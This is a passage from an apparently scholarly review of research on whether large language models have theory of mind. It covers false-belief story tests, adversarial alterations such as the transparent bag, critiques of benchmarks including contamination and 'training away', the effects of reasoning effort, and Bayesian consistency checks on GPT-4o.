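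Another problem was that the right answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model could get full marks by giving that answer regardless of the story. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested nothing either way, or suggested that the speaker did know. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did, and in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral version it answered that it couldn't tell. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not distinguish the neutral version from the one suggesting that the speaker knew. For every story, it also answered that somebody had made an offensive remark. Its excellent score on the original test probably owed a lot to a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

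### Beliefs nested six deep

Street and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested longer chains of belief. Although the paper is dated 2026, they queried Google's models in February 2023 and OpenAI's in December 2023 and January 2024. They count the reader's own belief about the character as an order, so the ordinary Sally story is second-order for them, and their sixth order would be the fifth in the scheme used so far.

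They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 statements to judge true or false. Ten of the statements were about nested mental states, from the second to the sixth order. The other ten were about facts in the story and had equally complex grammar, which helps to separate difficulty reasoning about mental states from difficulty understanding complex sentences. More than 29,000 people in the UK took part, and each judged one statement.

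On the statements about mental states, people scored 90.4%, GPT-4 88.6% and Google's Flan-PaLM 84.3%. The difference between people and GPT-4 was not statistically significant. People and both models scored between 6 and 9 percentage points higher on the factual statements. Half of the statements were true, so LaMDA, an older Google model that answered "true" every time, scored 50%.

Street and colleagues got one human answer per statement by taking the majority view of everyone who had judged it. The human score of 90.4% is therefore a group result, and a typical individual would probably do worse.

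Street and colleagues also write that GPT-4 outscored adults at the sixth order, 93% to 82%. Each order had only 14 statements, which they put to each model in four slightly different ways, so the gap is 52 correct answers out of 56 against 46. They found that this difference was not statistically significant, but people's lead at the fifth order, 55 to 46, was. Scores did not fall steadily as the nesting got deeper. GPT-4 did worst at the fourth order, and people did better at the fifth than at the fourth. With so few statements, the wording of particular ones may have affected scores as much as the depth of nesting did.

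### Could the statistics of language be enough?

Some psychologists believe that children learn to attribute beliefs by hearing people talk about what others think and want. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-3 to help test this idea. GPT-3 learned from text, without a body or a social life, and nobody built a concept of a person into it. If it still expects characters to act on their beliefs, text alone can teach that expectation.

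Trott and colleagues wrote 12 stories in 16 versions each. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, either while he watches or while he is out of the room. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to "box" and "basket". Every version mentioned both places twice, and the order of mention varied, so counting words or picking the last place mentioned would not help GPT-3 answer correctly.

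GPT-3 gave the higher probability to the right place 74.5% of the time, and people were right 82.7% of the time. For the human figure, Trott and colleagues excluded 513 of the 1,156 participants because they had failed a check on whether they had followed the story. With those participants included, accuracy among everyone who named one of the two places was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

The more informative comparison, which did not depend on the totals, tested whether GPT-3's probabilities were enough to predict people's answers. Adding whether Sean had seen the book move improved the predictions a good deal, so people were responding to what Sean knew in a way that GPT-3's probabilities did not capture.

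Other models have shown the same result. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same stories to 41 models with downloadable weights. Fourteen responded reliably to what the character knew. The best reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3, and none could fully account for the human answers. The models were mostly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the study left out the leading commercial ones, so its scores don't show what the best models can do.

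In the study, both people and models were more likely to name the old location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" than after "Sean goes to get the book from the". We tend to say that somebody *thinks* something when it may be untrue, and a model can learn that from text. In a false-belief story, the word "thinks" therefore makes a reader more likely to give the right answer, even before any reasoning about Sean.

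In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) extended the approach to six tasks, together called EPITOME. They again used the 2022 version of GPT-3, partly because OpenAI had not trained it by reinforcement learning on human ratings. Such training would have taught it more than the statistics of text.

| Task | What the reader has to work out | GPT-3 | People |
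|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Where a character thinks an object is | 74% | 83% |
| Recursive mind-reading | Mental states nested up to seven deep | 73% | 85% |
| Short story | Unstated feelings in a story by Hemingway | 62% | 46% |
| Strange Stories | Why someone says something not literally true | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | Whether "it's cold in here" is a request | 50% | 62% |
| Scalar implicature, using "some" | Whether "some" means "not all", given what the speaker has checked | 25% | 56% |
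| Scalar implicature, using numbers | The same, with a number in place of "some" | 45% | 72% |

Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-3 and people on three of six tasks: the short story, the Strange Stories and the indirect requests. The indirect requests should not count. In those stories the heater is broken, and whether a remark is a request depends on whether the speaker knows that. GPT-3 classed every remark as a request, whatever the speaker knew, so it was right only about the half that were requests.

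On the short story, however, GPT-3 answered all of the ordinary comprehension questions correctly, and people who also did so averaged 57% on the questions about feelings. Much of GPT-3's lead over the average participant may be due to careful reading.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on recursive mind-reading beyond five levels of nesting, though it still beat chance on equally nested facts that did not involve minds. People stayed above chance through all seven levels.

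Saying that a model "only learned the statistics of language" describes where its ability came from, but leaves open whether that ability is a theory of mind. Kosinski argues that a model might develop something like theory of mind because its training text is full of people with differing beliefs. A model could also learn a collection of shortcuts from the same text.

### Where the tests have stopped being informative

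Language models have scored at or near the maximum on the standard false-belief story since 2023, including all three that Strachan and colleagues tested. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,860 new questions covering eight kinds of task. A GPT-4 model from November 2023 beat the 20 graduate students who took the test on the false-belief questions, but scored about ten percentage points below them overall. We learn almost nothing about a model released in 2026 when it passes the plain Sally story, since much weaker models passed it too.

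Researchers have been moving to harder tasks. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) compares six models with people on tasks that required planning actions to give other characters particular beliefs, some true and some false. The newest models did better than people when the belief had to be false, but GPT-5 succeeded only 60–70% of the time when it had to achieve three or more such goals at once.

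### Other routes to the right answer

The simplest rival explanation is contamination, meaning the test items or close variants of them were in the model's training data. The model can then recall the right answer, as it can with the Sally story.

If a model does worse on new items than on published items of equal difficulty, recall was probably helping. Equal difficulty matters because difficulty also affects scores. LLaMA2-70B did better on Strachan and colleagues' new hinting items, but so did people, which suggests that the new items were easier. Across the four tests with new items, the only significant drop was GPT-3.5's on the faux pas test, where it was already failing the published items. This is reasonable evidence that the models had not memorised the answers.

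Success on new questions is weaker evidence against a learned template than against memorized answers. In most transfer stories, one person puts something away and leaves, another moves it, and the first comes back. A model that has learned this pattern can answer with the original location, whatever the names and objects. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is how GPT-4 beat people on their false-belief questions, even though every question was new.

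True-belief controls are a better check because they keep most of the story's structure but change the correct answer. If Sean stays in the room while Anna moves the book out of the box, a model that follows the template will still answer "box", which is now wrong. But these controls have also been published, so a model can learn the exception for a character who watches the move as part of the template.

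A model might also guess from what is usual. In the example from Hu and colleagues, it expects Anne to look for her fork in the kitchen because that is where forks belong. Besides moving the fork, researchers can measure how likely each answer was without the story:

corrected score = P(answer | story) ÷ P(answer | no story)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives "kitchen" a probability of 60% and "bedroom" 5% without any story. It then reads that Anne left her fork in the kitchen and Sally moved it to the bedroom while Anne was out, and the probabilities become 66% and 30%. The model gets the item right because "kitchen" is still ahead, but the story multiplied the probability of "kitchen" by only 1.1 and that of "bedroom" by six. The story shifted the model towards the wrong answer, and the model was right only because it already associated forks with kitchens. Jones and colleagues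 corrected for such starting probabilities in the recursive mind-reading task, where some of the possible answers were much longer than others and so less probable from the start.

Hu and colleagues add a fourth possibility, which they call "training away". A researcher publishes a story that a commercial model gets wrong. The company, which may also have a record of the researcher's queries, trains the model on that story or gives it extra instructions. When the model then gets the story right, observers conclude that its understanding of other minds has improved, although the company has fixed only that failure. Training away can make a single product seem to improve from month to month, whereas ordinary contamination can make a new model look better than an old one.

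Outsiders can rarely confirm that this has happened, because they cannot see what a company trains on. It may have happened with some of Kosinski's stories, because his preprint came out in February 2023 and the GPT-4 version he tested dates from June, although he added the true-belief controls in later revisions.

Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models, whose weights a researcher can download and keep frozen. If a frozen model gets a story right a year after publication, patching can't be the reason. For a commercial model, a researcher could write twice as many stories as she needs, publish half and keep the rest off the company's servers. If a later version improves much more on the published half, patching is the likely reason. She can use each private story only once, since testing the model on it sends it to the company.

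### What a good score supports

By 2023, GPT-4 gave the answers that people give on standard false-belief stories, hints, irony and the Strange Stories. The answer claim was therefore true of it for these tests, no matter how it produced the answers, including by recall.

Success on a test supports claims only about tasks of that kind. Jones and colleagues point out that people who do well on one test of theory of mind do not reliably do well on another, so there is little reason to assume that a model will. GPT-3, for example, scored 83% on the Strange Stories but 25% on a test of what "some" implies.

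Good controls support a little more. GPT-4 changed its answer when Sam looked in the bag or heard from her cousin, and when a remark implied that the speaker already knew. Its answers depended on what the character could have found out, so no rule as simple as "repeat the label" or "people never know" explains them. This gives us reason to expect GPT-4 to answer correctly about Tom's meeting room in a new story where he either has or hasn't read the message. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 would answer correctly if Tom glimpsed the new room number on a colleague's screen, because none of these controls tested whether it could recognise an unfamiliar way of finding something out.

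## What do failures on altered tests show?

In the same month that Kosinski's preprint came out, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story of Sam and the popcorn by making the bag transparent. Sam could then see what was in the bag without opening it or asking anyone, but GPT-3.5 no longer gave the right answer.

### The transparent bag

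In the original story, Sam cannot see the popcorn inside the bag and can only read the label, which says "chocolate". When asked to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. The altered story makes the bag transparent plastic and removes the sentence about Sam not seeing inside. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the correct answer is "popcorn", but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

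Kosinski had also used an indirect prompt, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating whatever she thinks is in it. GPT-3.5 got the altered story right on this prompt, giving popcorn a probability of 58% and chocolate 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but he traced it to a stray double space in his text that made "chocolate" the more likely answer. If a double space can reverse a result, a single prompt is weak evidence of either success or failure.

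Ullman altered the bag story in three other ways and made four changes to a transfer story. In the transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is out.

| Label | Change to the story | Right answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| 1B | Sam cannot read | Neither | Chocolate (98%) |
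| 1C | A trusted friend has told Sam what is in the bag | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| 1D | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| 2A | The cat's containers are transparent | New place | Old place (94%) |
| 2B | The cat is on the containers, not in them | New place | Old place (97%) |
| 2C | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | New place | Old place (97%) |
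| 2D | Mark comes back too, and the question is about him | New place | Old place (99%) |

The question about Mark is especially revealing because answering it requires no knowledge of glass or plastic. Mark moved the cat himself, yet GPT-3.5's answer fits a pattern in which anyone who comes back expects the object to be in its old place.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine solves a hundred problems such as 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261. The failure suggests that it memorised the answers to the easy problems, not that it has learned 99% of multiplication.

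In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) built a larger, 183-question test from the same alterations. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.) An early version of GPT-4 got 97.5% of questions right on the original transfer stories. It got 83% right when someone had told the character about the move, and 69% when the question was about the other person. It got none right when the containers were transparent or the object was on them.

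An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 67% with transparent containers and 71% with objects on top. It did worse on the original stories, so it may have earned these scores by naming the object's real location more often, rather than by understanding transparency better.

### Stricter scoring and harder stories

Other researchers made the tests harder in different ways. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations that characters leave and rejoin. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee and misses hearing that Linda's new dog is a golden retriever. The model has to choose what Kailey believes about the breed, list everyone who knows it, and answer yes or no to whether each person knows it. Under the strictest scoring, the model gets credit only if it correctly answers every type of question about the same piece of information.

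Graduate students passed 87.5% of the 32 sets of questions they answered. GPT-4, told to think step by step, passed 26.6% in June 2023, and the same version passed 14.8% in October. Kim and colleagues call a model's success on a single question "illusory" when the model fails related ones.

The figure is low partly because a model had to answer every question in a set correctly to pass. A model that got each of five questions right 80% of the time, independently, would pass only about a third of the sets. The students also had fewer chances to make a mistake, because the researchers didn't ask them the yes/no questions, which they thought would be redundant. Models have improved since. The reasoning model o1-preview got every question right for 44% of the sets, according to scores that Kim and others published in 2025 and de Haan and colleagues reproduce.

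*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program, ExploreToM, that searches for stories a given model would get wrong. It builds plots from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone about it. It records what each character knows after each action, so it can work out the right answers without a language model. It adds three actions at a time, questions the model being tested, and favours the plots that produce the most mistakes. Some plots include a secret onlooker or a character distracted by a phone.

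The headline results were 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Each was that model's lowest score among 18 sets of stories, and the program had chosen the stories because that model made mistakes on them. A model that guessed at random would also score below chance on stories chosen because it guessed wrong. In random samples of the questions generated against each model, GPT-4o got 61% right and Llama got 57%. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the performance as slightly above chance, which fits these averages better than it fits the headline figures.

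Still, the stories that the program had selected to be difficult for Llama were also difficult for GPT-4o, which scored only 68% on them. People could answer the questions; in a check of 100, a human reader agreed with 99 of the program's answers.

Much of the difficulty, however, was in keeping track of events rather than differences between minds. GPT-4o got 58% right on questions where the answer depended on which character the question was about, but only 37% on questions where the answer would be the same for every character, which required only keeping track of what had happened. A model that loses track of an object will also get characters' beliefs about that object wrong.

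Sclar and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on such stories. Its score on ToMi, an older set of Sally-style stories, rose from 68% to 95%, but the improvement did not extend to the conversations about Kailey and others, where its score stayed below 1%. The researchers attribute this to the conversations being much longer than the training stories.

### New alterations for newer models

Once an alteration is public, a developer can train a model to handle it, so a newer model's success on Ullman's own stories would prove little. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories on the same principles and gave them to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, testing Claude both with and without its step-by-step reasoning. A correct answer with correct reasoning earned one point. A model could earn half a point if its reasoning was nearly correct, or if it corrected a mistake when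 asked to explain it.

The table adds up the published scores. The first column covers two questions on each of five alterations: 1A, 1B, 1C, 1D and 2C.

| Model | Five alterations (out of 10) | Transparent containers, 2A (out of 2) | "On" instead of "in", 2B (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
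| Claude without reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Each alteration was tested with only one story, so the differences between models in the first column are weak evidence that the models differ. The difference between that column and the other two is too large to dismiss, but it may be due to the stories used.

In 2A, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves for school. Lin moves the flower to an aquarium and leaves too. In 2B, Adu puts a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. At the end of both stories, Adu comes back into the room, and the last sentence is "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." The model then completes two sentences, about where Adu thinks the flower is and where he will look for it. De Haan and colleagues expect the answer to be the new place, because Adu would see the flower as soon as he looked in its direction.

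These two items are not quite fair. Neither story mentions Adu looking around, whereas Ullman's version of 2B mentioned that John looked around the room. The last sentence may mean only that Adu doesn't know how the flower got to its new place, but a reader could also naturally take it to mean that he doesn't know it has moved. The question of where he "will look for" the flower encourages that reading, since people don't usually look for something in plain view. Nobody gave these items to people, so we don't know how many would give the expected answer.

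However, Claude's summary of its reasoning on 2B shows no sign that it noticed the ambiguity. Claude goes through the events in order, points out that Adu was away when the flower moved, and calls the story "a classic false belief task". It doesn't mention whether Adu could see a flower on top of a suitcase. That looks more like recognising a familiar test than choosing between two readings, although the summary may leave out some of the reasoning.

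De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that recognising the test could be a shortcut. They doubt that it explains the models' progress, because it would not help with the other kinds of theory-of-mind task on which models have improved. In their view, 2A and 2B are hard because the reader has to picture the room. A simple check would be to ask the model whether someone standing at the door could see the flower. If it answers yes but still gets the question about Adu wrong, a failure to picture the room does not explain the error.

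De Haan and colleagues also argue that reasoning models find the right answer more reliably but do not reason in a fundamentally new way. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it himself, and then reads the words "nike shoes". Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes, but corrected this when asked why. De Haan and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability, and that step-by-step reasoning makes unusual wording less likely to mislead it. They connect this with a 2025 finding by Yue and others that reasoning models get better at finding solutions that the underlying model could already reach.

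This is plausible, but Claude's correction is weak support for it. The question "Why?" may have suggested that the first answer was wrong, and Claude's reply began, "You're right to question this!" The researchers also acknowledge that switching off Claude's reasoning does not turn it back into the model it was before reasoning training. As a better test, they propose giving the same stories many times to a reasoning model and to the model it was built from, to see whether the earlier model ever finds the answers.

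### When longer reasoning hurts

Reasoning does not always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three sets of tests. The reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on one set, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third, HiToM, which has beliefs nested up to four deep and characters who deceive each other. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69% at its highest. The setting made little difference on the other two sets.

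Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning harms performance on complex tasks, but some of the mistakes they counted may be responses that were cut off before reaching an answer. Where they could, they limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek R1's mistakes on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where English text reaches that limit. Such cut-offs would also fit their finding that a small Qwen model improved from 48% to 71% when they stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

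De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures with a clearer sign that more reasoning can do harm. On a reworded version of ToMi, moving OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high reasoning effort raised its score from 62.5% to 99.5% on stories in which the character is mistaken, but lowered it from 65.5% to 28.5% on stories in which the character is right. Its average stayed at 64%. More reasoning apparently made o3-mini more likely to conclude that a character was mistaken, whether or not that was so.

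The same tendency would produce the wrong answers about Adu's flower. Reasoning does not inevitably cause it, because o1's score on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% with more effort. A study that reported only an average, or only results on false-belief stories, would not reveal the problem in o3-mini.

### Why people fail too

Strachan and colleagues gave stories with alterations like Ullman's to 757 people and to GPT models. The models did badly, as in earlier studies, but the people also failed on half of the alterations.

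One possible reason for these failures is that the alterations change the physical situation. To answer the transparent bag item correctly, a reader has to recognize that Sam can see through the plastic, as well as work out what Sam would then believe. Hu and colleagues warn that adversarial items like this can add auxiliary demands, which turn a test of theory of mind into a test of general reasoning.

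Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the exact step GPT-4 was missing. They made small additions to 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels and ran each version 20 times. In the basic version, GPT-4 chose the right contents 20% of the time. Calling the container "see-through", or adding that anyone could see inside it, made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that the character looks at it "and recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%.

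Mentioning the contents so directly nearly gives the answer away, so Pi and colleagues tried two more versions. When the character looked and recognised what the label said, the score was only 27%, so the extra words alone explain little of the gain. In the version where she "visualizes" what is inside, the score was 56%, so mentioning her mind and the contents explains some of the gain but not all.

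It seems that GPT-4 could often work out what a character believes once the story said she recognised the contents, but did not infer that recognition itself. This agrees with Kosinski's finding that GPT-4 usually answered correctly when Sam looked into the bag and the story spelled out what she saw. Pi and colleagues point out that inferring that someone recognises what they look at is arguably part of theory of mind. Their result shows more precisely where GPT-4 failed, but it still counts as a failure.

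Another reason for failure is that writers usually leave out what doesn't matter, so readers learn to treat the details they do get as clues. This can also make ordinary tests too easy. Kim and colleagues give the example of a story that states that Carlos did not see the apple move and so does not know where it is. They used conversations partly to avoid such hints, although their characters still announce that they are leaving. When Sclar and colleagues had a language model turn their bare plots into natural prose, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, partly because the prose sometimes made the characters' mental states more explicit.

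In an altered story, the same habits lead to the wrong answer. If Sam can see the popcorn, the label hardly matters, and a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful give too much weight to such details. They add that models learn to predict surprising events, because people seldom write down anything as obvious as a woman seeing popcorn and believing it is popcorn.

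People may be making similar assumptions. In the comments on the LessWrong post *a tom test popcorn or chocolate*, one reader admitted to answering "chocolate" too, and complained that the story gave either too little information or too much. One comment doesn't prove this, but researchers could ask people who fail these items how they understood them.

### How to design a fair alteration

A fair alteration changes only one thing, as Pi and colleagues did, so that a drop in the score has only one likely cause. It also needs controls with the same demands. A researcher could use the versions below for Sam's bag. In each version, the bag contains popcorn and is labeled "chocolate".

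| Version | Right answer | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sam looks at a brown paper bag and reads the label | Chocolate | The starting point |
| The paper is blue instead of brown | Chocolate | Whether any change of wording throws the model off |
| The bag is clear plastic instead of paper | Popcorn | Whether the model sees that Sam can now see inside |
| The bag is clear plastic, but Sam has her eyes shut while a friend reads her the label | Chocolate | Whether the model answers "popcorn" for every clear bag |
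| The bag is clear plastic, and the question is what food a photograph of it would show | Popcorn | Whether the model knows that clear plastic is see-through |

If a model fails on both Sam and the photograph, it may simply be wrong about whether the popcorn is visible through the plastic. If it is right about the photograph but wrong about Sam, it treats the popcorn as visible but does not apply this to her. The version with Sam's eyes shut checks whether the model has merely learned a new template, in which a character always knows what is in a clear container.

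Researchers should ask people the same questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's score falls from 95% with the paper bag to 60% with the plastic one, and the model's falls from 95% to 55%. The altered story is then hard or unclear for everybody, and we learn little from the model's drop about how it differs from people. If people stay at 90% while the model falls to 20%, the model has a problem that people don't. Testing people first would also let researchers find and rewrite ambiguous items, like the ones about Adu's flower, before testing any model.

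A researcher would need many stories of each kind, several runs of each, and more than one wording of the question, since a double space affected GPT-3.5's answers. If she uses a program to search for the stories a model is most likely to fail, she should report the model's average on unselected stories alongside its worst result.

### What one failure counts against

Success on varied, well-controlled alterations supports the robustness claim for the kinds of change tested. Claude with reasoning answered correctly in new stories involving the friend's advice, the phone call and the label that Jake wrote himself. A model that always predicted that a returning character would look in the old place would have failed when Lin phoned Adu about the move. The result is promising but needs repeating, because each alteration had only one story. It also does not extend to cases where the reader has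 to infer what a character can see.

If a model consistently fails a fair altered item, its answers are not robust to that alteration. GPT-4 scored 20% on items with transparent containers, where guessing would give 50%, so its errors were systematic, and the misleading label was biasing it toward the wrong answer.

Shapira and colleagues go much further and hold that a model does not have theory of mind in general if it fails even one theory-of-mind task. By that rule, many of the people Strachan and colleagues tested would not have it either. Ullman's multiplication example is persuasive because his imaginary machine fails completely as soon as the numbers get large. A person who makes a mistake with 213 × 261 may still know how to multiply, and we would check her working or give her more problems before deciding she doesn't.

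The same caution applies to the transparent bag test. A model will answer "chocolate" if it keeps track of beliefs but fails to infer that someone looking at the bag recognises what is inside, or if it keeps track of nothing and repeats the label. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to tell the model that the person recognises the contents and see whether the answer changes.

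## Do a model's answers come from one consistent account of how minds work?

The consistency claim is true of a language model if its predictions of actions and its inferences of mental states fit one account of how minds produce behaviour, even if that account is wrong. Most false-belief tests can't show whether the claim is true, because they only check whether the model can predict what a character will think or do from what he has seen.

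### A causal model run in two directions

Psychologists who take the word "theory" seriously treat a theory of mind as a causal model, a set of assumptions about what causes what. In this model, what people see shapes their beliefs, and they act on their beliefs and desires, weighing what they want against the effort involved.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a computer model of how people use such a theory to infer someone's beliefs, desires and percepts together from the way he moves. In one scenario, a hungry student can see a Korean food truck but not the second parking space, round a corner. If he walks past the Korean truck to look, he is probably hoping to find a truck he likes better there. Researchers call this inverse planning because the observer inverts the process by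 which she would choose her own actions, as *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) explains.

For the backward step, the observer uses Bayes' rule, as in the explanation of Sally's walk to the basket:

P(belief, desire | action) = P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire) ÷ P(action)

Suppose the student prefers either Korean or Mexican food, and believes either that a Mexican truck is round the corner or that the space is empty. The observer starts out thinking that all four combinations are equally likely. (The numbers are invented.)

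| He prefers | He believes that round the corner there is | Probability beforehand | Probability that he would walk past the Korean truck | Probability once he has walked past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | A Mexican truck | 25% | 90% | 82% |
| Mexican | Nothing | 25% | 10% | 9% |
| Korean | A Mexican truck | 25% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Korean | Nothing | 25% | 5% | 4.5% |

For the first row, 0.90 × 0.25 is 0.225. The four rows add up to 0.275, which is P(action), so the probability of the first row given the action is 0.225 ÷ 0.275, or 82%. From one short walk, the observer has learned about both his desire and his belief, and she is now 91% sure that he prefers Mexican food and 86% sure that he thinks the truck is there.

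The fourth column contains her forward predictions, which determine the last column when combined with the starting probabilities. If she made these predictions and then concluded that he probably prefers Korean food, she would contradict herself, unless she had already thought that a preference for Korean food was more than ten times as likely. A researcher can therefore check a language model for consistency without knowing the right answers, by comparing its backward inferences with the ones its own predictions imply.

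### Fruit in a room, films at a festival

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ran this check on GPT-4o in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that a theory of mind must be coherent, abstract and consistent. A coherent theory combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions. An abstract theory applies the same principles when the setting changes. A consistent theory uses the same causal model for predictions and explanations.

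In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. There are nine possibilities for the real contents, nine for his beliefs and three for his desires, which makes 243 combinations. For each combination, GPT-4o predicted which container Jason would open, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to the words "box" and "basket".

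The second setting is a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so Alex can see only one. Each film is an action film, a romance or both. Each combination of fruit in the first setting has a matching combination of films, and waiting replaces walking.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a simple program that weighs beliefs, desires and costs as people are thought to do, and with versions of the program that ignore some of these. The full program matched GPT-4o best in both settings. They then reversed the questions, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking for his beliefs, desires or both.

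They tested consistency in two ways. The stricter test uses Bayes' rule to calculate which inferences GPT-4o's predictions imply, and correlates these with the inferences it made. The more lenient test checks whether GPT-4o would have predicted the action from the mental state it inferred. The table combines their results with figures from the 2025 version by Muchovej, Royka and colleagues and from a shorter early paper, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

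| Measure | Actions | Beliefs | Desires | Beliefs and desires together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between fruit and film answers | .48 | .78 | .18 | .39 |
| Strict consistency test, fruit | – | Not positive | Not positive | Not positive |
| Strict consistency test, films | – | .03 | .57 | .13 |
| Lenient consistency test, fruit | – | 78% | 58% | 56% |
| Lenient consistency test, films | – | 81% | 83% | 89% |

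Muchovej and colleagues expected a system with a theory of mind to score at or near the maximum throughout. They conclude that GPT-4o predicts actions sensibly in a single setting but has no abstract or consistent theory behind its predictions.

### How much the fruit and films show

In the fruit setting, the human-like program predicts "box" 85% of the time, because Jason has reason to cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. A system that always answered "box" would therefore match the program 85% of the time, and GPT-4o matched it 87% of the time. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o answered "box" for 180 of the 243 combinations and agreed with the program on 212, so it must have answered "basket" in 34 of the 36 cases where the program did, and in 29 where the program didn't. A system that always answered "box" would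 have missed all 36, so GPT-4o's predictions did depend on what Jason believed and wanted.

With films, GPT-4o's match with the program fell to 60%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o predicted the later film in all 36 cases where the program did and in 97 others, so whenever the two differed, GPT-4o predicted waiting.

Some of those predictions are reasonable, because the two settings aren't quite equivalent. If Jason dislikes oranges, he can still take an apple from a mixed box, but if Alex dislikes romance, he can't avoid it in an action romance and may prefer to wait for a pure action film. This could explain 18 of the 97 cases, and another 18 if someone who likes both genres would wait for a film that combines them.

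The wording of the questions may explain some of the rest. In the early paper's prompts, the fruit question is which container John (as Jason was then called) *would* take fruit from, but the film question is which screening Alex *should* go to. The film prompt also includes the truth about the films, so anyone asked for advice might recommend the one Alex would enjoy, even if he mistakenly expects to enjoy the other. The lenient scores for films are the same in the early and later papers, so the later results probably come from the same wording.

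The consistency results are also more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Each question in the lenient test appeared once with each of the two possible actions, so a model that named mental states at random would pass about half the time. GPT-4o did little better than that on desires in the fruit setting, but much better in the film setting. The scores for beliefs and desires together rest on only 18 questions per setting, and GPT-4o passed 10 with fruit and 16 with films. Muchovej and colleagues write that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated". That is too strong for the film setting, where they described the agreement as "striking" in their early paper.

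GPT-4o was most consistent in the setting where it least resembled the human-like program. A model can therefore resemble people without being consistent, or reason about films in the same strange way in both directions.

Another problem with the strict test is that Bayes' rule requires a starting probability for each mental state, and Muchovej and colleagues describe no step for finding GPT-4o's. The formulas in the early paper in effect treat all the possible beliefs as equally likely at the start. But the prompt gives the box's contents, and people's beliefs are usually true, so GPT-4o could sensibly start by expecting Jason to be right. A model that did this would do badly on the strict test even if it were perfectly consistent.

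It is also unclear whether the probability of the next word measures how confident GPT-4o is about Jason. The method overestimates the probability of answers that the model writes in more than one piece, such as "dislikes", which it writes as "dis" and "likes". Muchovej and colleagues think this makes little difference because it affects all their tasks. But "dislikes" is an answer only to questions about desires, which had the lowest correlation between the two settings.

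They did not give the questions to people either, and people may not be as consistent as the human-like program, which follows its own rules perfectly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that people's stated beliefs and actions also break the rules of probability, and raises the question of how much coherence is enough for talk of beliefs to be useful. If people's answers about fruit and films correlated at .6, GPT-4o's .48 would look more human-like.

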